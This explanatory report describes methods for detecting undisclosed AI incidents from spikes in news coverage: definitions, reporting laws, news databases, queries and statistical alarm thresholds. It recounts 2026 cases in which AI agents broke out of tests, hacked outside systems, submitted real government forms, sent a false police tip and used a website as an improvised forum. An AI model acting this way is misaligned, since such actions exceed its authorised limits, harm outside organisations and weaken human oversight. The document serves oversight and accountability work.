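# Detecting undisclosed AI incidents from spikes in news coverage

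## What counts as an undisclosed AI incident

Monitoring news coverage for spikes is a proposed way to detect undisclosed AI incidents, which are failures in AI systems that the companies behind them have not reported. A program counts the news articles that match a query each day, compares the count with that of an ordinary day, and raises an alarm when it is unusually high. Someone then works out what happened and checks whether the developer has acknowledged it. The method is a backstop for when the developer's own reporting fails.

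Two cases from 2026 show how that report can fail. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent (a model that uses software tools to take actions on its own) breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare scheme. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. Both companies chose when to disclose and to whom, so outsiders who want to learn of such events sooner, or at all, need a source other than the developer.

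The people who keep records of AI failures disagree on the definitions that determine whether these cases count as undisclosed incidents, and for which weeks.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI failures in the news. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system has led, directly or indirectly, to injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to one of those harms.

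The OECD's monitor sorts what it finds into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. It has no separate category for near misses, which are events that could have become incidents but did not. Most near misses would be classed as hazards, along with things that are hardly events, such as a known flaw that has not yet affected anyone.

Other record-keepers define AI incidents differently. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the main definitions and found that most policy bodies require realised harm, while several public databases do not. The AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone, includes both alleged harms and near harms. A detector may therefore perform well against one list and poorly against another because the lists include different kinds of events. From here on, "AI incident" has the OECD's meaning unless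 otherwise stated.

Neither harm-based definition fits the events that caused the most alarm in 2026, in which a model did something nobody had told it to do, often without hurting anyone. In October, the US federal agencies for standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA) coined the term "SI control incident" for these events. SI stands for "super intelligence", the current administration's name for advanced AI. The agencies' *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) applies the term when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator put in place to limit the task or maintain human oversight. An event can meet this definition without causing harm or affecting anyone outside the company.

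If an attacker hijacks the agent with text hidden in a web page (a prompt injection), the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed by the attacker rather than "uninstructed", so it is not the primary cause of a control incident. They also distinguish control incidents, where the AI system is the source of the trouble, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system is the target, though one event can be both. The same document defines a control near miss as an occurrence that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

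*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that different definitions classify very differently. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model went to the State Department's website and submitted the real form instead. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nothing had compromised its systems. The episode is at most a hazard under the OECD definitions, since it is hard to identify a harm, but it is close to a textbook example of a control incident.

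The term "undisclosed incident" therefore has to cover more than incidents as the OECD defines them. It means an AI incident, or an uninstructed action by a model during testing, that the developer has not disclosed by a stated date. Disclosure means the developer's own statement that the event happened. The recipient matters because a company may tell a regulator but not the public. The date matters because an undisclosed incident may be disclosed later, as the Gemini hacks were to the public after nearly two months.

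### What developers had to report as of December 2026

Reporting duties aimed at AI developers are recent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found reporting mandates for general-purpose AI in only two jurisdictions, China and the European Union, as of July 2025. Several US states have since adopted their own. The US federal government has not, but some rules not written for AI can still apply to AI companies. Merken and Scarcella (2026) list the main ones in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if no data was stolen and neither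 investors nor consumers were affected.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | 72 hours | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |
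| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | In force; EU enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Original start date August 2026 |
| US federal key practices | Organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents | None | Voluntary |

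California's law has the most detailed trigger. Under the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It must report any "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
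- a catastrophic risk comes to pass and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

A risk is "catastrophic" only if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. New York first planned its own threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final RAISE Act adopts California's definition instead, and Illinois uses essentially the same one.

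Reports under SB 53 go to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk to life, the 24-hour notice goes to an appropriate authority, such as the police. The public will not see these reports, because California exempts them from its public-records law and the Office will publish only an anonymised, aggregated summary each year, beginning in 2027. A developer could therefore have met every legal duty even though someone watching the news saw no sign of the incident. The Office must also give the public a channel for reporting critical safety incidents, which anyone who finds one through the news could use.

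The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance distinguishes between two articles of the EU AI Act. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, meaning systems in uses that the Act singles out as sensitive, and Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models. Under Article 55, a provider such as OpenAI must track and document serious incidents involving its own models and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for such models. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

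Article 73 sets firmer deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days otherwise. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* gave August 2026 as the starting date, but it dates from the consultation stage, so the date is worth checking against the current Act before relying on Article 73. Article 55 is the relevant provision for models that escape from a developer's own tests, whatever Article 73's starting date.

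The federal government has so far relied on requests. The ten October key practices are voluntary. The last three tell developers to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly, and an earlier one advises them to set up a channel for outsiders to report control incidents to them. In the same month the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, reacting to the visa applications, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, which is a stronger demand than anything in federal statute. Hoefer reports that it then put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a disclosure process. In early November, when NIST announced its report *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), it still listed sharing incident information as future work.

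### Why the 2026 breakouts mostly fell below the thresholds

As the term is used in 2026, a breakout is an episode in which an agent leaves its test environment and acts on outside systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fischer and Presta, the breakout led to no death or injury and no serious harm to property. It was therefore neither an injurious weight theft nor an injurious loss of control under California's list, and it fell far short of a catastrophe. The remaining category is deception. To report the breakout as deception, OpenAI would have had to conclude that its models had deceived the company, rather than merely got past a barrier, and that the deception had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

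Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition. The 72-hour limits in New York and Illinois will not change that, because a shorter deadline doesn't make an event outside the definition reportable. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote SB 53, called the law's omission of such events a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen the law after the hack, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

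European law is less clear. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta think this definition arguably excludes the Hugging Face breach, but they add that the Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, consider the Hugging Face breach reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. The uncertainty comes partly from the drafting, since the definition refers to AI systems but Article 55 applies the term to models. *AI Act Incident Notification* treats the two as contradictory.

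OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published in September, that the company had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry its agents had targeted in May. OpenAI also did not report a case in which its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be reading "serious incident" narrowly. That reading is at least defensible on the text of the Act, so the law may not bring these events to light.

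As of early December, the AI Office had not opened a formal investigation in response. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. This was true in the everyday sense, since the EU was inquiring into what OpenAI had told the regulator and how both companies contain their models. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said in early December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according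 to Bloomberg reporting summarised by Stanciuc in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

If an investigation does open, the companies have an obvious defence, because the AI Act exempts research and both breaches happened during testing. Lawyers have questioned whether the AI Office has any authority over them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Until this is settled, developers can argue that they don't have to tell EU regulators about incidents during testing, the kind that dominated 2026.

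### Four states of an undisclosed incident

With the law covering so little, much depends on who else knows. An undisclosed incident can be in any of four states:

- **(a)** Nobody outside the developer knows of it, and perhaps nobody inside does either.
- **(b)** A victim or some other third party knows, but has not spoken publicly.
- **(c)** The event is in the news, but no report names the developer.
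- **(d)** The news names the developer, and the developer has not acknowledged the event.

State (a) does happen. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. For about two months, Anthropic did not know what its model had done. A legal deadline like California's 15 days does not help during that time, because it runs from discovery.

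The Gemini hacks were probably in state (b) during the weeks before they became public. An outside laboratory was running the test and three companies were affected, so people outside Google could have known about the hacks, but the public heard nothing until a reporter called. An incident reported confidentially to a regulator looks much the same from outside, because the developer has told an authority but not the public.

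A hypothetical example of state (c) would be a trade paper reporting that a software registry has blocked a flood of strange automated requests and cannot tell who sent them. A search for "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" would miss that story. A search for words that describe the event might find it, but someone would then have to connect the event to a developer, which could be slow.

The RubyGems case passed through state (d) in September. Independent security researchers published an account saying that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and had tried, among other things, to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation. OpenAI had now publicly acknowledged the contact with RubyGems but not the alleged attack, and the AI Office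 still had no formal report. Cases like this are the reason to record exactly what a developer has acknowledged, and to whom, instead of a plain yes or no.

News monitoring can detect an event only in states (c) and (d). The article count is the number of articles published on a given day that match a query. In states (a) and (b), nobody has published anything about the event, so it does not affect the count, however serious it is. A better query or a lower threshold will not help, because there are no articles about the event to find. The OECD, whose monitor also uses news, acknowledges that publicly reported incidents are probably only a subset of those that happen.

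A detector can pick up an event when it moves from one state to another. In the RubyGems episode, about four months passed between the agents' activity and the researchers' account. Outsiders with the skill and patience to investigate did the hard part of the detection, and an alarm could only have alerted people who had not yet noticed their discovery.

### Three tests for a backstop

The first test is whether the method finds events that the developer has not yet disclosed. Only alarms on those events count, but it is easy to score a detector on other events by mistake. For example, OpenAI itself announced the Hugging Face breach. A detector that raised an alarm over coverage of that announcement would have been working properly, but its owner would have learned nothing new.

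The second is whether it finds them early enough to matter. The natural measure is lead time, the number of days by which an alarm comes before the developer's disclosure (negative if it comes after). For RubyGems, an alarm on the day the researchers published would have come at most a week before OpenAI's reply and about four months after the event. A week's lead is useful mainly if someone can act on it, for example if a regulator can ask for logs before anyone deletes them or other possible victims can check their own systems. The reporting laws give a rough yardstick, since legislators who chose 72 hours or 15 days evidently thought that delays on that scale make a difference.

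The third test, and I would expect the hardest to pass, is whether the method avoids failing for the same reasons as voluntary reporting.

Developers sometimes stay silent because they do not know about an incident, as with the Philadelphia tip. Sometimes they want to finish investigating first, as OpenAI did over the Australian breach, and it later apologised for waiting. They may also read the law narrowly and conclude that they don't need to report. Hoefer notes another reason, which is that a candid report is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer trying to prevent the next failure.

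Journalists are free of most of these motives, but they may depend on the developer for the facts. If reporters mainly learn of breakouts from company announcements, they will miss most of the incidents that companies don't announce. Suppose 100 incidents occur and developers disclose 70 of them. The press covers 65 of those 70, because a disclosure is itself news, but only 3 of the 30 undisclosed incidents. News monitoring then finds 68 of the 100 incidents, but 27 appear in neither the developers' reports nor the news. Had the press covered disclosed and undisclosed incidents at the same 68% rate, it would have caught about 20 of the 30. News monitoring should therefore be judged as a backstop by the share of undisclosed incidents that reach the news independently of the developer, for example through outside researchers, as in the RubyGems case.

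## Choosing news sources, search terms and counts

The first decision in building a detector is what to count. Articles, outlets and events are all reasonable choices, but they can give very different totals for the same day.

Suppose a news agency reports that an AI agent has broken into a hospital's booking system. Sixty local papers republish the story on their websites, a technology site posts five updates of its own, and two national newspapers each write their own report.

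| Unit | Total for the day |
|---|---|
| Articles | 67 |
| Outlets | 63 |
| Different texts | 8 |
| Newsrooms that wrote their own report | 4 |
| Event clusters | 1 |

An event cluster is a group of articles that software has classified as covering the same event. OECD's *Event Registry data* defines a news event in nearly the same way.

The article count is the easiest of these to get, but also the easiest to inflate. The GDELT Project runs a free database of world news. Its *Identifying Breaking News Stories Across The World With Google’s Timeseries Insights API* describes a test in which software searched for place names that appeared far more often on 15 April 2019, the day of the Notre-Dame fire, than in the previous two weeks. The Seine came up 586 times against an expected 9. Steamfitters Local 449, a Pittsburgh union branch that the software had misclassified as a place, was also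 in the top five. Its mentions rose from 0 to 93 because many outlets republished one Associated Press story quoting its business manager.

The testers filtered out the union by ignoring names that had hardly appeared in the earlier weeks. That would be a bad fix for AI incidents, and removing the copies is safer. The victim of a breakout may be a small company or obscure software, so a jump from zero to 93 mentions of its name could be the best clue available.

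Counting each outlet at most once a day for each query prevents a site that publishes enormous numbers of articles from creating a spike by itself. It doesn't correct for republished agency stories, since every paper that runs one is a separate outlet. Kwak and An (2016), in *Two Tales of the World*, sampled ten days of 2015 from GDELT and from Event Registry, a commercial service. In both, the most prolific tenth of sources published nearly 80% of the articles. The average GDELT source had 90 articles in the sample, but the median source had 4. Among GDELT's 100 biggest sources, the number of articles a site published had almost no correlation with its web traffic, so a single site with a busy live blog can produce a spike in article counts that few people read.

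The number of event clusters doesn't reflect severity, because a serious breakout and a chatbot that insults a customer each add one cluster to the day's total. Cluster totals are better suited to tracking whether incidents are becoming more common over months or years.

The best count to use for an alarm is probably the number of newsrooms that wrote their own report. Four newsrooms that each decide to cover the hospital break-in are better evidence than sixty websites running the same feed. The plain article count is also worth keeping, because it takes no extra work and goes back years.

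### Removing syndicated copies

Software commonly finds copies by cutting each article into overlapping runs of, say, five words and calculating what fraction of those runs two articles have in common. Unrelated articles share almost none, while an agency story and its copies share nearly all. Local papers often cut the last few paragraphs of an agency story, so the fraction should be based on the shorter article. The program should then keep only the earliest article in each group of copies, because a later one would understate the lead time.

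This method misses paraphrases. A website that rewrites the agency's story without adding any reporting looks like another newsroom. Searching the text for phrases such as "the Associated Press reported" catches some of these, but an analyst will have to read the articles to find the rest.

The comparison also needs the full text of the articles. Event Registry supplies it and has an optional filter for duplicates. GDELT and Media Cloud, a free archive run by a group of US researchers, supply only headlines, links and other details. Their users have to download the pages or compare only the headlines. Comparing headlines is cruder because local editors often write their own.

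### GDELT, Event Registry and Media Cloud

| | GDELT | Event Registry | Media Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlets | 63,325 web domains in the first half of 2023 | Over 150,000 sources, by its own count | About 26,000 active sources |
| Languages | English, plus 65 that it translates into English | Over 60 | About 20 for searching |
| Delay | About 15 minutes | Minimal, by its own account | About a day |
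| Access | Free | Small free allowance, then from $90 a month | Free, up to 4,000 requests a week |
| Article text | No | Yes | No |
| Known faults | Duplicates; a 17-day gap in 2025 | Missed many active outlets in a 2015 comparison | Paywalls, blocked pages and broken feeds |

The GDELT outlet figure comes from *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (El Ouadi and Beskow, 2026), which counted 96.4 million articles over those six months, 36% of them in English. The figures for Event Registry's size and speed are the company's own, from *Use the power of AI to turn news content into actionable insights*. Most of the Media Cloud column comes from *Media Cloud 2.0* (Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026), written by its developers. The quota and the number of languages come from Media Cloud's own description of the service.

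GDELT's worst known failure is a gap of more than two weeks in its main article-level database. Klimin (2026), in *ReGKG-2025*, found no records from the evening of 14 June to the early hours of 2 July 2025, presumably because of a Google Cloud failure two days before the gap began. The University of Maryland reported that its Cyber Events Database, which uses news to find cyberattacks, had identified fewer events as a result. A detector for AI incidents would also have missed events. Klimin recovered only about 14% of the estimated volume from web archives and warned against using the result for exhaustive counts. A detector should therefore check the total number of articles each day and record a day with almost none as missing. Otherwise it will treat an outage as a quiet day, and the baseline for later days will be too low.

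Critics also point to errors in GDELT's event database, which codes who did what to whom. *Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records* (2026) cites an assessment that found the database about 55% accurate on key fields, with about 20% of records redundant. Those figures are a reason not to look for AI incidents in GDELT's coded events, but they are little evidence against simply counting articles that contain certain words. However, Bermejo and colleagues also criticise GDELT for duplication.

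Event Registry is the most convenient of the three for anyone who can pay. Its developers, Leban, Fortuna and colleagues, designed it to identify events from articles in different languages (*Cross-lingual detection of world events from news articles*), so it supplies clusters as well as articles. According to its price list, *Start free, then pay for the volume you use*, a daily count of matching articles over the last 30 days and a search for events cost 5 tokens each. Running both every day for ten queries would use 3,000 of the $90 plan's 5,000 tokens in a 30-day month. A year of past daily counts, for estimating a baseline, costs 10 tokens per query. The main doubt is about coverage. Kwak and An found that Event Registry lacked 40% of the most active tenth of GDELT's outlets, while GDELT lacked 13% of Event Registry's. Event Registry now reports far more sources and languages than they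 found, so the gap may have narrowed.

Media Cloud is slower, but an analyst can choose exactly which outlets to search. This helps when nobody has named the developer, since the first report of an incident may appear in a trade publication that covers software security or hospital technology. A search of 200 such outlets would pick up a small rise that would be hard to see in worldwide coverage. But the archive's coverage is uneven, and Bermejo and colleagues report that its number of stories has declined since 2022. They are unsure why, but suggest that websites may be blocking automated collection more strictly or publishing fewer of the feeds that Media Cloud reads.

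With no budget, it is reasonable to run the alarm on GDELT and check it against a Media Cloud panel a day later. The two services collect articles separately, so a fault in one is unlikely to affect the other.

### Building queries

The obvious query combines the name of a developer or product with a word for failure. The examples below use GDELT's search language, described in the GDELT Project's *GDELT DOC 2.0 API Debuts* (2017). An article must match every term or bracketed group, and "OR" means any one word in the group is enough. Nobody seems to have published a test of queries for AI incidents, so these are starting points.

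`(openai OR chatgpt OR anthropic OR claude OR gemini) (breach OR unauthorised OR unauthorized OR recall OR lawsuit)`

This query is broad, so it wrongly matches copyright lawsuits, which are routine for AI developers, and articles about unrelated data breaches that mention ChatGPT in passing. It can also match articles where "Claude" is a first name, "Gemini" is a star sign or "recall" means "remember". The query would miss a report that a model had "hacked" a company or "escaped" a test if none of the listed failure words appeared. It could also miss the visa applications, which a reporter might describe by writing that a model "submitted" real forms.

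`repeat3:"openai" (breach OR breached OR hacked OR unauthorised OR unauthorized) -lawsuit`

The second query is narrower, and each developer needs its own version. The "repeat3" term requires an article to mention OpenAI at least three times, which removes most passing references, and the minus sign excludes any article containing "lawsuit". The query still returns articles about hacks in which OpenAI was the victim, as well as commentary on breaches from months earlier. It misses short agency reports that name the company only once or twice. It would also lose coverage of a real breach once someone sued over it, so the exclusion works better in the first days of a story than later.

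`("ai agent" OR "ai agents" OR "automated requests" OR bots) (registry OR server OR database OR portal) (unauthorised OR unauthorized OR intrusion OR flood OR hacked)`

The third query, which includes no developer's name, is meant for cases like the hypothetical flood of requests to a software registry. It will also return marketing for security products and a lot of coverage of ordinary cybercrime, because criminals use bots too. It will miss any event that nobody has connected with computers. When an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip, a local report would probably have called it a hoax and used none of the query's terms. A query for hoax tips could have found such a report, but most of its results would have had nothing to do with AI.

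Comparing links and dropping articles that another query has already found leaves only the stories the third query adds. Adding "-openai -anthropic" to the third query instead could remove relevant stories, because an article about an unexplained intrusion in late 2026 may well mention the Hugging Face breach as background.

GDELT translates articles into English, so English queries work across many languages, but the translation may turn another language's word for "breach" into "violation" or "leak". Adding synonyms to the query helps, but it also brings in more irrelevant matches. GDELT can exclude some of these by requiring two words to appear near each other, for example within 20 words.

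An analyst can test a query by reading 100 of the articles it returns and noting how many describe a real AI failure, then running it over weeks when a known incident was in the news. GDELT's daily totals go back further than its lists of articles. The GDELT Project's *DOC 2.0 Updates* explains that a list covers only the last three months of whatever period the user asks for, and each request returns at most 250 articles. A busy query therefore needs many short requests, and saving the list every day is simplest. Whenever the wording of a query changes, such as when a developer releases a product under a new name, the analyst needs to recalculate past counts with the new wording, or the extra matches will look like a rise in coverage.

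Once an alarm has led to a particular event, a more specific query can track coverage of that event alone. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) used short "fingerprints" of this kind to find coverage of disasters and terrorist attacks in Media Cloud. Each disaster had a unique fingerprint, but 2% of the attacks shared theirs with another attack. AI incidents may be harder to tell apart, since many involve the same few developers and have no particular location. The victim's name is probably the most useful term to add.

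### Dividing by the day's news

A raw count rises and falls with the amount of news. Outlets publish less at weekends, and more about AI when a company releases a new model. Dividing the matches by the total number of articles gives a term frequency, usually expressed per thousand articles. These invented figures show the difference that the choice of total makes:

| Day | All articles | AI articles | Matches | Per 1,000 articles | Per 1,000 AI articles |
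|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Wednesday | 300,000 | 4,000 | 40 | 0.13 | 10 |
| Sunday | 180,000 | 2,400 | 24 | 0.13 | 10 |
| Wednesday with a big product launch | 300,000 | 8,000 | 80 | 0.27 | 10 |
| Wednesday with a breakout in the news | 300,000 | 4,400 | 440 | 1.47 | 100 |

In raw counts, every Monday would look like a jump from Sunday. Dividing by the total number of news articles removes that pattern, but the product launch still doubles the figure because some of the extra AI articles mention an old breach or a lawsuit. Dividing by the number of AI articles also removes the effect of the launch. The breakout stands out on every measure.

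Dividing by AI news can also hide an incident. Suppose the launch brings 4,000 extra articles that contain no failure words, and on the same day a small breakout brings 40 that do. There are now 80 matches in about 8,000 AI articles, which is the usual 10 per thousand, even though half of the matches are about the breakout. It is therefore better to base the alarm on the share of all news and use the share of AI news to help explain it. If only the share of all news has risen, a product launch may be the cause, but someone should still read the headlines.

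By default, GDELT reports matching coverage as a percentage of all the coverage it monitors, but it can also give raw counts alongside the daily total. Media Cloud shows both the count and the percentage for whichever outlets the user selects. Calculating a percentage of AI news instead requires a second, broad query for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "chatbot". GDELT can also smooth its charts with a moving average, but a detector should not use this option because the GDELT Project warns that heavy smoothing can move a peak several days or even weeks later, which would use up the lead time.

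The same correction matters over longer periods. At AAAI 2026, a large AI research conference, the OECD (2026) presented an analysis of data from its incident monitor. The number of reported AI incidents was rising, but it stayed stable relative to all the AI-related events the monitor detected, so most of the rise seems to go along with growth in AI news generally. A detector that compared this month's raw count with last year's would raise alarms constantly, even if incidents made up the same share of AI news as before.

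AI could still be causing more harm than it used to despite this finding. The OECD divided the number of incidents by the number of events in the news, so if both grow at the same rate, the share stays constant while incidents increase. The share also doesn't show how incidents have changed relative to the number of people using AI or the number of tasks they give it.

### Why the AI Incident Database is no substitute for a count

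The AI Incident Database attaches news reports to each of its entries, and the number of reports was originally meant to indicate public interest in the incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents with 4,743 reports, an average of about five each and a maximum of 58. However, a single prolific contributor often submits many of the reports for an incident. One such contributor reported stopping the search when new articles no longer added anything interesting or when time ran out.

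A contributor who stops at that point leaves out most of the repetitive coverage that makes up a spike. A story that 300 outlets covered in much the same way might have four reports in the database, while a complicated dispute that produced new details every week might have 20. Richards and colleagues decided not to use the number of reports as a key factor in their analysis.

The entries are still useful for testing a detector because they describe events it should find. An analyst can measure an event's coverage by taking its date and the names involved from the database and counting the matching articles in GDELT or Media Cloud.

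## Setting the threshold for an alarm

The query returns a count every day, and someone has to decide how large a count should trigger an alarm. If the threshold is too low, analysts spend their time reading about product launches and lawsuits, but if it is too high, they mistake coverage of a real incident for an ordinary busy day.

The example used throughout is an invented daily count of articles that combine a developer's name with words for failure. On ordinary days, when no undisclosed incident is in the news, the count averages 40 with a standard deviation of 20, which means that a typical day's count is about 20 articles above or below the average.

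### Comparing today with a moving baseline

The simplest rule measures how far today's count is above the recent average, in standard deviations:

`z = (x_t - m) / s`

Here `x_t` is the count on day t, `m` is the mean count over the baseline days and `s` is their standard deviation. A common choice is to raise an alarm when z is above 3. In the example the limit is 40 + 3 × 20 = 100, so 101 articles raise an alarm. The baseline period moves forward one day at a time, so it follows slow changes such as the growth of AI news.

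Health agencies have long used this rule to look for disease outbreaks in records of hospital visits. The best-known version, C2, comes from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It uses a seven-day baseline and skips the two days before the day being tested. Coverage of an event can build up over several days, and without that gap the early articles would raise the baseline for the later ones.

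Seven days are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably. Their counts will sometimes be unusually similar by chance, which makes an ordinary eighth day look extreme. If counts followed a bell curve and an analyst knew the true mean and standard deviation, about one ordinary day in 740 would have a z above 3. With estimates from seven days, it would be about one in 65, and with estimates from 28 days, about one in 300.

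Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009), in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, measured how much C2 could be improved. They added artificial visits to real records from 308 military health facilities and 340 hospital emergency departments, and set the thresholds so that every version of the rule flagged 1% of days. On the military data, the original C2 detected 40.6% of the additions. A version with a 28-day baseline and three other changes, all described below, detected 82.0%. On the emergency department data, the best version raised detection from 40.2% to 64.8%. Since the improved versions raised no more alarms than the original, there is little reason to use the seven-day baseline when a year of past counts is available.

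### Poisson and negative binomial limits

An analyst with very little past data might instead estimate the standard deviation as the square root of the mean daily count. This relationship holds for the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events happen in a day when they occur independently at a steady average rate. For a mean of 40 articles, the standard deviation is 6.32 and the three-standard-deviation limit is 40 + 3 × 6.32 ≈ 58.97, so 59 or more articles would raise an alarm. If articles really did appear independently, the count would reach 59 on 0.29% of days, or about once a year.

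Articles do not appear independently, because sixty papers can republish the same agency story and newsrooms follow each other's reporting. Article counts therefore vary more than a Poisson distribution would predict. In the example, the standard deviation is 20, so the variance is 400, ten times that of a Poisson distribution with the same mean of 40.

The negative binomial distribution allows for this clumping. It has a second parameter, `r`, which an analyst can calculate from the mean and standard deviation:

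`r = m² / (s² - m)`

For the example, r = 1,600 / 360 = 40/9, or about 4.44. A smaller r means more clumping. The probability of exactly x articles in a day is

`P(x) = Γ(x + r) / (x! Γ(r)) × (r / (r + m))^r × (m / (r + m))^x`

where `x!` is the factorial of x and `Γ` is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. With the example's values, this is easy to build up in a spreadsheet:

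`P(0) = 0.1^(40/9) = 0.0000359`

`P(x + 1) = P(x) × (4 + 0.9x) / (x + 1)`

The probabilities from P(0) to P(58) add up to 0.834, so the count reaches 59 or more on the other 16.6% of ordinary days, or about one day in six. The limit produces about 60 false alarms a year, when it should have produced one.

The probabilities from P(0) to P(100) add up to 0.9905, so the count exceeds 100 on 0.95% of ordinary days. A limit of 100 is three standard deviations above the mean, as before, but a bell curve would put only 0.135% of days above it. The negative binomial figure is seven times higher because very busy days are more common than they would be under a bell curve.

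The formula for r works only if the variance is larger than the mean. If it isn't, the Poisson limit is reasonable. Either way, an analyst should check the limit by counting how many days in the past year exceeded it, since real news coverage may not follow a standard distribution.

### Weekends and earlier spikes

Suppose the example's average of 40 articles a day comes from averages of 48 on weekdays and 20 at weekends. The difference between the two accounts for 160 of the variance of 400. With separate baselines, the remaining standard deviation is the square root of 240, or 15.5, and the three-standard-deviation limits are about 94 on weekdays and 66 at weekends. An incident that adds 60 articles to an average Sunday brings the count to 80, so the weekend limit would catch it but a single limit of 100 would not.

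Separate baselines for weekdays and weekends improve detection in some data and worsen it in others. Tokars and colleagues, who counted public holidays as weekends, found that separate baselines raised detection from 79.4% to 82.0% in military records, which included many clinics that close at weekends. In emergency departments, which are about equally busy every day, separate baselines lowered detection from 64.8% to 62.1%, because each baseline had to include older data to cover enough days.

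*What's unusual in online disease outbreak news?* (Collier, 2010) tested alarm rules on BioCaster, a system that collected online reports of disease outbreaks. Each pair of disease and country averaged 1.37 articles on a weekday and 0.49 on a weekend day, but using separate baselines for weekdays and weekends only raised a combined accuracy score from 0.629 to 0.633 out of 1. Dividing each day's article count by that day's total news removes much of the weekly pattern, so it makes sense to try that first.

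An earlier spike causes more trouble than weekends do. Suppose a big story brings 200 articles on one day of a seven-day baseline, and the other six days are ordinary. The baseline's mean and standard deviation both rise to 63, so the limit jumps from 100 to about 250. Until that day drops out of the baseline a week later, a new incident would need more than 200 extra articles to raise an alarm.

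The GDELT Project's test on the Notre-Dame fire shows the same effect. The day after the fire, the cathedral was still getting heavy coverage, but the software no longer flagged it because the two-week baseline now included the day of the fire. This is convenient for someone who wants only new stories, but it is a weakness for detecting AI incidents, since a second breakout at the same company could go unnoticed if it came soon after the first.

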